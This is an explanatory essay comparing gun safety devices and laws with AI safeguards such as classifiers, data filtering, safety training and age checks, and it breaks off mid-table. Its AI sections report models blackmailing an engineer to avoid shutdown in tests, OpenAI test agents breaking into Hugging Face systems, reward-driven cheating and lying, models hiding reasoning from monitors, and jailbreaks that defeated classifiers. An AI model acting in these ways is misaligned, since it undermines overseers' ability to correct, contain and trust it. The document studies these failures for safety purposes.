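Loretta Weinberg meant the law to encourage research, and she compared it to the laws that require seat belts and airbags. But a seat-belt law makes every carmaker install a part that already exists. Under New Jersey's law, the first company to succeed with a smart gun would have ended the sale of all ordinary pistols in the state, including its own. Manufacturers therefore had reason to hope that nobody would succeed, and gun owners had reason to stop the first sale wherever it happened. Kopel, the gun-rights lawyer, asked who would want to sell a smart gun knowing that the sale would impose a handgun ban on New Jersey.

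In 2005 Congress weakened the other source of pressure on manufacturers, lawsuits, by passing the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. The act bars most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Supporters argued that a company should not have to pay for a criminal's misuse of a lawful product that worked as designed, and that cities were trying to bankrupt the industry. The act still allows suits over defective designs, unless someone fired the gun by a deliberate act that was also a criminal offense. In that case, the law treats that act as the only cause of the injury.

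The exception can cover accidents much like the one that killed Kenzo Dix. In 2001, a 13-year-old Illinois boy took the magazine out of his father's Beretta, thought the pistol was empty, and shot and killed his friend Josh Adames. The Adames family argued that the gun should have had a magazine disconnect. In *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the act barred the claim because the boy had meant to pull the trigger and a juvenile court had found that doing so was involuntary manslaughter.

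The first real test of New Jersey's law came in 2014. Armatix, a German company, had made the iP1, a pistol that fired only when it detected a radio signal from a special watch nearby. A shop in California and another in Maryland announced that they would stock it. MPR News reports that both received a flood of angry calls and messages from people who considered the New Jersey law a violation of the right to bear arms. Andy Raymond, co-owner of the Maryland shop, said he had received several death threats. Both shops gave in to the pressure and dropped their plans to sell the pistol.

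Raymond had said on video that the gun might appeal to people who had never wanted one at home because of their children, and that he thought more gun buyers would be a good thing. Gun-control critics of smart guns had feared this effect in 1998. Opponents of smart guns in 2014 had a different objection. Lawrence Keane of the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade group, said the reaction was unsurprising because people saw the gun as part of a push for gun control. He said his organization opposed New Jersey's mandate but not the technology, and that anyone who thought there was a market should be free to build "a better mousetrap". He also worried that batteries and electronics could fail when someone's life depended on them.

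Loretta Weinberg came to agree that her law was blocking the technology. She offered to repeal the mandate if the NRA would publicly agree not to stand in the technology's way, and said she got no reply. The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence, adds that the iP1 was a failure because magnets could disable its lock. A hacker demonstrated this in 2017, so the flaw can't explain the hostility of 2014. But a successful launch would have put a gun on sale whose central feature was easy to defeat.

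In 2019 New Jersey replaced the mandate with a much weaker one. Dealers may keep selling ordinary handguns, but once a state commission approves a personalized gun, each dealer has 60 days to start offering at least one. Giffords lists the penalties as a fine of up to $500 for a first offense, a fine of up to $1,000 for a second, and a six-month suspension of the dealer's license for a third. *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns* (2023), from the New Jersey Attorney General's Office, reports that the commission agreed in July 2023 on what a gun would need to qualify, but still had to design the tests and an application process.

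By then the most likely candidate, an American start-up called Biofire, had already refused to apply. It had begun taking orders for a pistol that recognizes its owner's fingerprint or face. Its chief executive, Kai Kloepfer, told The Trace that the company opposes mandates of any kind because it wants good relations with gun shops, and forcing paperwork on them damages those relations. Loretta Weinberg replied that a manufacturer should care more about making a good product than about whether shops have to sell it. Kloepfer also had a practical reason for caution, since New Jersey has more than 300 gun stores and he said Biofire was years away from being able to fill wholesale orders.

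### California's rules for new pistols

California regulates the design of new guns more directly. Licensed dealers may generally sell only handgun models on an official roster, and most new semiautomatic models must have both a loaded-chamber indicator and a magazine disconnect to be added. From 2013 the state also enforced a microstamping rule, under which the gun must mark each cartridge with a microscopic code for the gun's make, model and serial number. Older models could stay on the roster without these features. Californians could therefore buy some third-generation Glocks but not the fourth and fifth generations sold in most of the country, as AmmoLand's *California’s New Glock Ban Returns to Judge Who Blocked Handgun Roster* (2026) points out.

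Gun-rights groups see the design standards for California's handgun roster as a ban by other means. In its *Appellees' Supplemental Brief* (2025), the California Rifle & Pistol Association argues that almost no handgun on the market has the required combination of features, and that no manufacturer has adopted microstamping. It says the law keeps safer guns from Californians, including models with controls on both sides that suit left-handed shooters, while most state employees may buy what they like. It also objects on principle to the state making people own guns with parts they don't want. NRA-ILA (2026) calls the standards "arbitrary".

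The legal test makes it hard for the state to defend its requirement by counting lives saved. In *Bruen* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that a law restricting conduct protected by the Second Amendment must fit the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. AmmoLand argues that under this test, policy arguments and crime statistics can't save a law. To meet the test, the California Department of Justice's *Appellant's Supplemental Brief* (2025) compares requiring the two devices to eighteenth-century laws on storing gunpowder, which also aimed to prevent accidents by regulating something needed to fire a gun. The challengers reply that those laws only made people keep excess powder in a special container or on the top floor, and didn't stop anyone from buying a gun.

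In 2023 two federal judges sided with the challengers. Judge Cormac Carney found it implausible that pistols without these features were unacceptably dangerous when nearly all the pistols sold in California lacked them under an exemption for older models (quoted in Zimmerman, *Judge Issues Order Blocking California's Handgun Roster, Microstamping, Magazine Disconnect*). Judge Dana Sabraw reached a similar result in a second case but suspended his order during the appeal (Workman 2023, *Prelim. Injunction Granted Against Parts of Cal. 'Unsafe Handguns Act'*).

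The state did not keep microstamping in force, and the legislature has postponed a revised version until at least 2028. The other two requirements remain. The Justice Department's *United States v. State of California* (2026), the complaint in its July 2026 lawsuit over the roster, lists the indicator and the disconnect among the conditions for sale. As of August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had not yet decided the appeal in Judge Sabraw's case, according to Firearms Policy Coalition's *FPC Moves to Block California’s Glock Ban* (2026).

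The best evidence of what manufacturers will do comes from the period since 2023. Before Judge Carney's ruling, dealers in California could sell 32 semiautomatic pistols with both an indicator and a disconnect, from four manufacturers. By the end of April 2025, after the microstamping rule had lapsed, the state counted another 73 with one or both features, from more than a dozen companies, including Smith & Wesson, Ruger and Sig Sauer. The figures come from the state, which wants to win the case, and some of the added pistols have only one of the two devices. Still, microstamping seems to have been a major reason new models stayed out. Once the state stopped requiring a feature that nobody made, established companies were willing to add ordinary mechanical ones to sell in a large market.

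Since July 1, 2026, California has barred dealers from selling pistols that can easily be turned into machine guns with a small illegal part, often called a Glock switch. Jefferson Public Radio's *Can California protect its gun control laws?* (2026) cites federal figures showing that the number of converted pistols recovered in crimes rose by 784% between 2019 and 2023. State officials say the law directs manufacturers to redesign their guns and does not ban Glocks. Justice Department lawyers (2026) call it a ban on the country's most popular type of handgun. AmmoLand argues that the state should punish the people who install the switches, which are already illegal, and that the internal part the law targets helps stop a dropped Glock from firing.

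Courts have so far disagreed about such laws. In July a judge let California enforce its version while the federal suit goes on, and in August gun-rights groups asked Judge Sabraw to block it. A federal judge in Maryland refused to block a similar law due to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to CBS News' *Maryland's attorney general praises court ruling keeping state's "Glock ban" in effect* (2026). On September 30 another federal judge blocked Connecticut's version as probably unconstitutional, according to Keller's *Glock Wins Bid To Block Conn. Convertible Pistol Sale Ban* (2026).

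### Three smart guns on sale

Maryland has kept the most regular record of personalized handgun technology. A law passed in 2000 requires the state's Handgun Roster Board to review the technology every year. The board, whose members include police, an engineer, an NRA representative and a campaigner against gun violence, had almost nothing to report for much of the time since. Its twenty-fifth review, *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026), found three models on sale in the United States, one of them approved in Maryland.

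| Pistol | How it recognizes a user | Price | Position in Maryland, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biofire Smart Gun | Fingerprint and face | From $1,499 | Approved December 2024 |
| Lodestar LNK9 | Fingerprint, PIN code and Bluetooth | $994.99 | Application under way |
| Free State Firearms Sentry | Radio signal from a ring | $1,895 to $3,495 | Not submitted |

All three come from small companies, which sell through their own websites or a few dealers and have not disclosed how many guns they have sold. No major manufacturer has publicly announced plans for a personalized gun. Colt, Remington and FN each said at some point that they were working on one, but the Board sees no sign that any of them still is.

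The Board also knew of no new public evaluation of the technology since a 2013 review by the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department. It read public documents and commissioned no tests. It stressed that it had approved the Biofire pistol only as legal to sell, and had not judged it safer or better than any other gun.

Some members had objected to that approval because they worried that electronics and batteries could fail when the owner needed to fire. Lodestar recommends charging its pistol every day, though a "deep sleep" mode extends the battery life to five days. Members also worried that someone might remove or alter the lock, or that a hacker might make an electronically controlled pistol fire automatically.

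Their worry that owners would trust the device and stop locking the gun away is more concrete than when Philip Cook raised it a quarter of a century ago. Biofire now markets its pistol as one that people can keep in the open in a living room, and the Board did not see how this would comply with Maryland's storage law. A working fingerprint lock would still stop a child from firing that pistol, but the lock might not work, or owners might become as casual about their other guns.

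The Board also thought each model was useful for only a few purposes. The Biofire pistol might suit home defense but not hunting or police work, so an owner might need several guns, which would increase gun sales. The Sentry has one police user, a sheriff's office in Real County, Texas, which has issued it for transporting prisoners. But its ring gives weaker protection than a fingerprint, since anyone wearing the ring could presumably fire the gun.

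### Mandates, demand, reliability or liability?

Biofire told the Board that mandates slow the adoption of the technology they are meant to promote. The Board found some support for this in its own records, because progress picked up at roughly the time New Jersey repealed its original law. The timing suggests a link, but smartphones also made fingerprint and face recognition cheap and familiar in those years. New Jersey's law can't have caused the boycott of Smith & Wesson, which came two years before it, and seven years after the repeal, the big manufacturers have not come back. The law was one obstacle among several, though it clearly made matters worse in 2014, when it turned one Maryland shop's decision into a threat to gun owners in New Jersey.

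California's experience also counts against the broader claim that mandates always backfire. Its rule on indicators and disconnects provoked many lawsuits, but manufacturers still built pistols to meet it. The parts existed, the market was large, and a company that complied gained sales. By contrast, a company that succeeded under New Jersey's original law would have triggered a ban on ordinary handguns, including most of its own.

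Weak demand is harder to judge, because until recently people had no personalized gun to buy. Price must matter. A retail listing in AmmoLand's article shows four Glocks at $411 to $893, three of them with an optical sight included, so a Biofire costs roughly two to four times as much. The 1997 survey isn't much help in judging demand, because it covered people who were unlikely to buy a gun, and a company can't stay in business by selling to such people.

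Demand may also be low even for a cheap device that works, because the buyer pays for it and puts up with the inconvenience while much of the benefit goes to someone else, such as a child or a visiting friend. Many shooters dislike the magazine disconnect, for example, because it leaves them unable to fire while changing magazines. Choosing a safer gun is therefore a social problem in Alvin Weinberg's sense. Building the safeguard into the gun removes the need for daily care, but somebody still has to choose the safer gun unless the law requires it.

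Poor reliability is the best explanation for the slow spread of personalized guns. The Board concluded that no model had yet proved broadly dependable, and the iP1 reached the market with a serious flaw in its lock. Donald Sebastian, who oversaw smart-gun research at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told MPR News in 2014 that the solution was for respected professionals such as the police to use the guns and show that they work. But police forces want proof before they switch. Independent tests could help break this deadlock, but surprisingly, nobody has published a major one since 2013. Reliability does little to explain the slow spread of indicators and disconnects, which are simple mechanical parts that manufacturers have known how to make for decades.

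For these simpler devices, the lack of outside pressure is a better explanation. Lawsuits led Smith & Wesson to negotiate, so liability can influence a manufacturer, and the 2005 act removed much of that threat. But the act can't explain why so few pistols had the devices before 2005. Lawsuits were hard to win even then, and the Dix family failed to win before three juries. With no federal regulator and few successful lawsuits, state legislatures became the main source of pressure. If the Ninth Circuit rules against California, manufacturers could be free to drop the indicator and the disconnect from new models in the one large market that requires both.

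## Which AI harms can built-in safeguards reach?

Most pistol makers have added safety devices only under pressure, but the leading AI developers already put safeguards into their products. These safeguards are technical measures in or around a model meant to prevent harmful behavior or use. They work best when someone can recognize a particular request or action as harmful as it happens. They do much less to prevent harm that builds up over many ordinary conversations, and most stop working when someone runs a copy of the model outside the developer's control.

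### How the main safeguards work

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. The model picks up facts, skills and styles of behavior from that text, including some the developer doesn't want. Further training turns it into an assistant.

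Developers can filter the data before pretraining begins. If they remove documents on making viruses more dangerous, for example, the model never learns much about the subject. But those documents may also teach useful biology. To avoid losing that knowledge, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has studied confining dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both good and harmful uses) to modules of the model that the developer can switch on or off.

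Safety training comes after pretraining. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, including refusals, and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A model trained this way usually refuses to help with a crime, but it still has the knowledge to do so. Removing the dangerous ability altogether would be safer, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that this has so far proved technically elusive and may damage too many useful abilities.

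A classifier is a separate program that reads what the user types, what the model writes, or both, and estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold, the system blocks the exchange or alerts a person. Choosing the threshold is difficult because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 95 dangerous conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of its alarms will be false. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more dangerous conversations through.

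Developers can also restrict who uses a model. By April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. According to the blogger Zvi, in *AI #163*, the company withheld the model from the public and gave cybersecurity companies access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair the world's critical software first.

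An age check restricts use in a similar way. A company can ask for an identity document, or it can estimate a user's age from a photograph or from how they use the account. Users who seem to be children then get a more limited version of the product.

Nearly all of these measures are passive protection from the user's point of view. Users don't have to remember to turn on a classifier the way a gun owner has to remember to use a trigger lock.

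### DeepMind's four kinds of risk

Shah and colleagues divide AI risks into four areas by cause, because a measure that stops a malicious person may do nothing about a malfunctioning machine. The areas can overlap. For instance, an AI system pursuing its own ends might recruit a criminal to help it.

| Risk | What goes wrong | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm | Safety training, classifiers, restricted release, protection against theft of the weights |
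| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend | Training in good behavior, monitoring, limits on what the AI can reach |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realizing it | Testing, gradual release, automatic checks on its actions, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from many people, organizations and AI systems interacting, with no single one at fault | New norms and institutions |

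Measures against misuse are meant to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would use them to do harm. One such measure is data filtering, which tries to prevent the model from ever gaining those abilities. The developer tests whether a model could do serious damage, adds safeguards if it could, and then has a "red team" of in-house or outside experts try to defeat them. Because real attackers may put in much more effort, Shah and colleagues suggest giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defenses.

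Misalignment calls for two lines of defense. The first is alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its designers or users intend. This depends on people being able to tell good behavior from bad, which gets harder as models become more capable than the people judging them, so the paper proposes using AI to help with the judging. In the second, developers assume that alignment has failed, so they monitor the model and limit what it can reach, as a company would with an employee it doesn't trust. Combining the two can backfire, because a model trained to avoid setting off the monitor may learn to hide its bad behavior instead of giving it up.

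The paper excludes mistakes from its scope because ordinary safety engineering already makes catastrophic human error very unlikely and should work about as well for AI. In one of its examples of a mistake, an AI running a power grid burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

Shah and colleagues also leave out structural risks, but for a different reason. They consider these a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own solution, and think an AI developer can do little about them because the solutions often require new norms or institutions. They count a harm as structural only if changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it, so by definition no safeguard in a single model is enough. Safeguards in every model might be enough, and they do call for common standards to keep competition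 from causing a race to the bottom on safety.

The paper sees some use for technical work here. If developers learn to align models to any target, regulators can demand more of them, much as Alvin Weinberg thought technology gave the social engineer more options. Critics who see safety as a matter of institutions would reply that the omitted category is the most important.

The paper covers only harms severe enough to significantly damage humanity as a whole. It does not cover a chatbot's part in the death of one teenager, although the four areas still help in thinking about such a case.

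### How well do safeguards against misuse hold?

Researchers could read the files on past gun deaths and judge which ones a safety device would have prevented. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophes that haven't happened, so developers measure how often a safeguard fails in a test. This doesn't measure how much harm the safeguard prevents.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports one of the clearest results on misuse. It describes a system of classifiers built at Anthropic and tested with 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get a model to answer forbidden questions about weapons. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The model refused only slightly more harmless requests with them, but used about 24% more computing power. In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people tried to defeat the system, and four got through every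 level.

A failure rate of 4.4% per attempt can understate the risk because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 16 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts aren't independent in practice, and a company can close the account of someone who repeatedly triggers its alarms. Still, a safeguard that stops nearly all casual misuse may only delay a patient expert.

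Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Its experts had found ways past the safeguards of every system they tested, but one model's safeguards against biological misuse took them about 40 times as long to defeat as those of a model released six months earlier. The improvement matters because most would-be attackers have less time and skill than the institute's staff.

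Data filtering did well in another 2025 study, *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before pretraining, then tried to teach the finished models the missing material. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, far longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the conversation, so filtering works best with other defenses. It also helps much more against misuse than against misalignment, because a model can lie without any special knowledge.

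### Training away a symptom

Anthropic's own researchers discuss misalignment in terms of symptoms and causes. In 2025 the company found that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train this behavior out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers measured how often it misbehaved in tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

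| Additional training | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| The same method with almost three times as much data | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user on the user's own dilemma | About 1% |

The 15% is surprising because all 10,000 examples showed an AI resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test. Explaining the reasons for good behavior worked far better than demonstrating it. The advice conversations matched the best of the other methods with one twenty-eighth of the data, even though a person faced the dilemma in those examples and the AI took no action.

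Another drawback of training directly on dilemmas like those in the test was that it lowered the score without improving the model's results on separate audits of its behavior. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is likely to "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". It can even be harmful, because it removes a warning sign while leaving most of the misbehavior in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

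The researchers think the underlying problem was that Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, whereas the tests had the model using software tools on its own. In this unfamiliar setting, the model seems to have treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in the science fiction in its training data. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, further training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

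This is good evidence that a technical measure can act on a cause as well as a symptom, at least where the cause is in the training. But most of the evidence comes from older models in invented situations, and a 19% blackmail rate is still high. In later work at the same company, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

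Lindsey also worries about monitoring. Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that depend on written reasoning will therefore miss more as models improve. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. These methods are already needed, because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do.

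### Can anyone trust the tests?

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that someone is testing it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models especially prone to reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect models to behave better under observation. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even if the absolute rates were wrong.

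The same doubt applies to an apparently hopeful trend at Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has pointed out that automated misalignment scores fall as models get bigger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan cautioned that the larger models are also more aware of being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

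Researchers draw very different conclusions from this. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes several who have become much less worried. David Dalrymple, a program director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that models absorb human values from human writing, and that progress is smooth enough for developers to learn from many failures.

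Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training models on human feedback, is far more worried. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, trace the problem to the training itself, which produces models that pursue high scores and will sometimes cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even.

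The two sides disagree mainly about whether failures will stay small enough to learn from. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation, in what became known as the Hugging Face hack. One can count this as a failure that people survived and studied. Christiano thinks it unfolded much as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control.

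The optimists have the stronger case about the products people use today. Even Zvi, a critic of the AI companies, grants in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards in practice solve most of the problems with current systems, "leaving the economic and social impacts". Those impacts are close to what Shah and colleagues call structural.

### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. This helps researchers, small companies and people who want to keep their data private, but it also limits how many copies a safeguard can cover. Classifiers, age checks and access restrictions usually run on the developer's computers, so they don't come with the download. Safety training does, but people can undo it with further training. The effects of filtering harmful material out of the training data last longest,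 because the model has less harmful knowledge for anyone to restore. A developer who discovers a flaw can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

An ability that a leading company keeps behind safeguards may therefore soon be available without them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

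Other measurements give longer delays. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public tests overstate open models' abilities. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity. The article predicts that the overall gap will grow, perhaps to nine months, as the United States tightens controls on chips and American companies make it harder to copy their models' reasoning.

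The delay can be valuable whether it lasts three months or ten. Project Glasswing is a fair example of the extra time Weinberg hoped for, because companies used the period of restricted access to look for and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. But publishing repairs can also help attackers. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users had received them.

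As with guns, the amount of substitution depends on who is causing the harm. If a classifier blocks 95% of dangerous requests, but half of the people it blocks get what they want from a downloaded model, it prevents only 47.5% of the harm. For people who aren't trying to do harm, it matters most whether the popular apps have the safeguard.

### Chatbots and self-harm among young users

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had become their son's closest confidant and had gone along with his plans when it should have intervened. Like the Dix family,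 both families argued that the product was defective. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others.

The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but that nobody stepped in. OpenAI answered in court that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had been at risk for years, and that he had broken its rules of use. Both accounts may be accurate. Shah and colleagues describe monitoring as detecting a danger and then responding to it, and if the complaint is right, the response was missing. Advice to call a helpline, like a loaded-chamber indicator on a gun, protects only someone who acts on it.

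In its court filing, OpenAI attributed the death to misuse of its product. The word fits poorly, since the boy was the only person in danger. On the family's account, the death looks more like what DeepMind calls a mistake or misalignment, depending on what the model could be said to know. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training could degrade over long conversations, which people who rely on a chatbot for company tend to have.

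In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and turn off features such as voice and memory. If the system detects signs of acute distress, reviewers decide whether to alert the parent. Like a trigger lock, these controls depend on the family to use them. The parent has to set them up and the teenager has to agree to the link. The teenager can later remove it, though the parent is notified.

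Age prediction requires less from the family. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating from an account's activity whether the user was under 18, and giving those who seemed to be minors a more restricted version. An adult wrongly treated as a child can prove their age. The company again has to choose a threshold, since catching more teenagers means wrongly restricting more adults. Character.AI went further in November 2025 and barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

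Very little public evidence shows whether any of this prevents self-harm. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version, so the share of bad answers fell by about three-fifths. The company wrote and graded the test itself. It deliberately chose hard cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower. But OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of its users had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which was about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

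Better answers from ChatGPT don't necessarily save lives, and the 1.2 million figure doesn't measure whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse, since many people were in despair before they opened it. To learn whether parental controls or age prediction reduce self-harm, researchers would have to compare similar teenagers with and without them. They would also have to count what happens on other services, because a teenager who loses access to one chatbot can open another. The British gas studies could draw on counts of deaths by every method, but nobody keeps a comparable count by chatbot.

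The safeguards also do not address much of the surrounding problem. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a survey of young people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. It found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a companion reported more loneliness. About 93% of the young people surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so a lack of friends does not explain why most of them used AI.

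The survey shows only an association between loneliness and chatbot use. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or something else may cause both, and Gallup's researchers wrote that their findings can't distinguish between these. The sample is also limited. According to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026), the 15,925 interviews took place between May 28 and August 21, and Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of the 16 countries. Companion use rose to 50% among daily AI users.

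The value of these safeguards depends on which explanation is right. If loneliness drives young people to chatbots, barring them from using one removes a symptom and possibly a comfort. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organization, in which most young people with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. If chatbots instead make people lonelier, a safeguard that reacts only to talk of suicide will miss most of the harm, because it happens in conversations that no classifier would flag.

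Safeguards also can't make treatment available. A chatbot can recommend a therapist, but that does little for a family that can't afford one or faces a long wait. Age checks stop protecting people when they turn 18. Gallup's sample included people up to age 22, and one of seven further lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 concerned the death of a 23-year-old.

The company does control the design of the product. The Raine family alleged that OpenAI had built ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence, with features such as a memory for personal details and a habit of agreeing with the user. If that is right, the product itself creates the danger and a crisis detector acts on it late. The company could reduce the danger by making the chatbot less agreeable or having it end long sessions. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors comes closest to this, since it follows Haddon's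 first strategy and avoids creating the hazard for that group. The ban also removed a use that those customers wanted, which helps explain why companies usually try a detector first.

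## Is AI safety a problem of engineering or of institutions?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went far outside their assigned tasks and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. An engineer might conclude that OpenAI needs better ways to train and contain its models. California's attorney general, who sued the company in November, blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The published evidence supports part of each explanation, though it is much more detailed about the agents than about the company. The two explanations reflect an older disagreement over whether anyone can make an AI model safe without changing the organizations and society around it.

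### Can a model be safe on its own?

System safety is an engineering tradition that treats safety as a property of the whole system of people, organizations and machines. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) of Delft University of Technology uses this tradition to criticize the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts that concentrated on technical ways to reduce risk. Dobbe relies heavily on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety.

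The argument rests on Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety. A model is reliable if it consistently gives the right output, and engineers can test that on the model alone. Its safety depends on what happens when particular people use it in a particular place. High reliability isn't sufficient for safety, because a malicious user can single out a group of people more effectively with an accurate facial recognition system. It isn't necessary either. Flights can be safe even when weather forecasts are wrong, because crews get new measurements during the flight and pilots train for sudden changes.

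On this view, general-purpose models are a special problem because they have no fixed use. Engineers who know what a system is for can list its hazards and work out what each part must do to avoid them. Dobbe also points to what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limit comparable to the strength of steel in a bridge, so developers keep adding functions and then patch the problems with more software instead of redesigning the system. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that builders of safety-critical systems should often choose something simpler. Dobbe argues that once developers know how a model tends to fail, the resulting harm is foreseeable, and they shouldn't leave it to ordinary users to notice.

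The aviation example is persuasive because pilots have the training and the time to correct a bad forecast. A teenager talking to a chatbot late at night has neither, so the model's reliability matters far more.

Dobbe goes too far in claiming that nobody can say anything about safety without knowing the context. The British gas industry changed one component, the gas, and suicides fell in homes whose circumstances it knew nothing about. Similarly, filtering text on biological threats out of a model's training data reduces the information it can provide on the subject, whoever is using it. One can reasonably say that such a model is less dangerous than an unfiltered one in almost any setting, even if one can't call it safe. System safety engineers could accept this, because they prefer removing a hazard at the design stage to controlling it later. They object mainly to filters and corrections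 that developers add to a finished model and then treat as proof of safety.

### Lessons from a reactor, a shuttle and a bank

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach to past disasters. The title adapts Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and AUC is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into the right categories. Weinberg admired Nader for preferring safer cars to lessons in careful driving, while Kroll and colleagues admire him for showing that responsibility for crashes is spread across society.

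They draw six lessons that they think AI developers have yet to learn.

| Lesson | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
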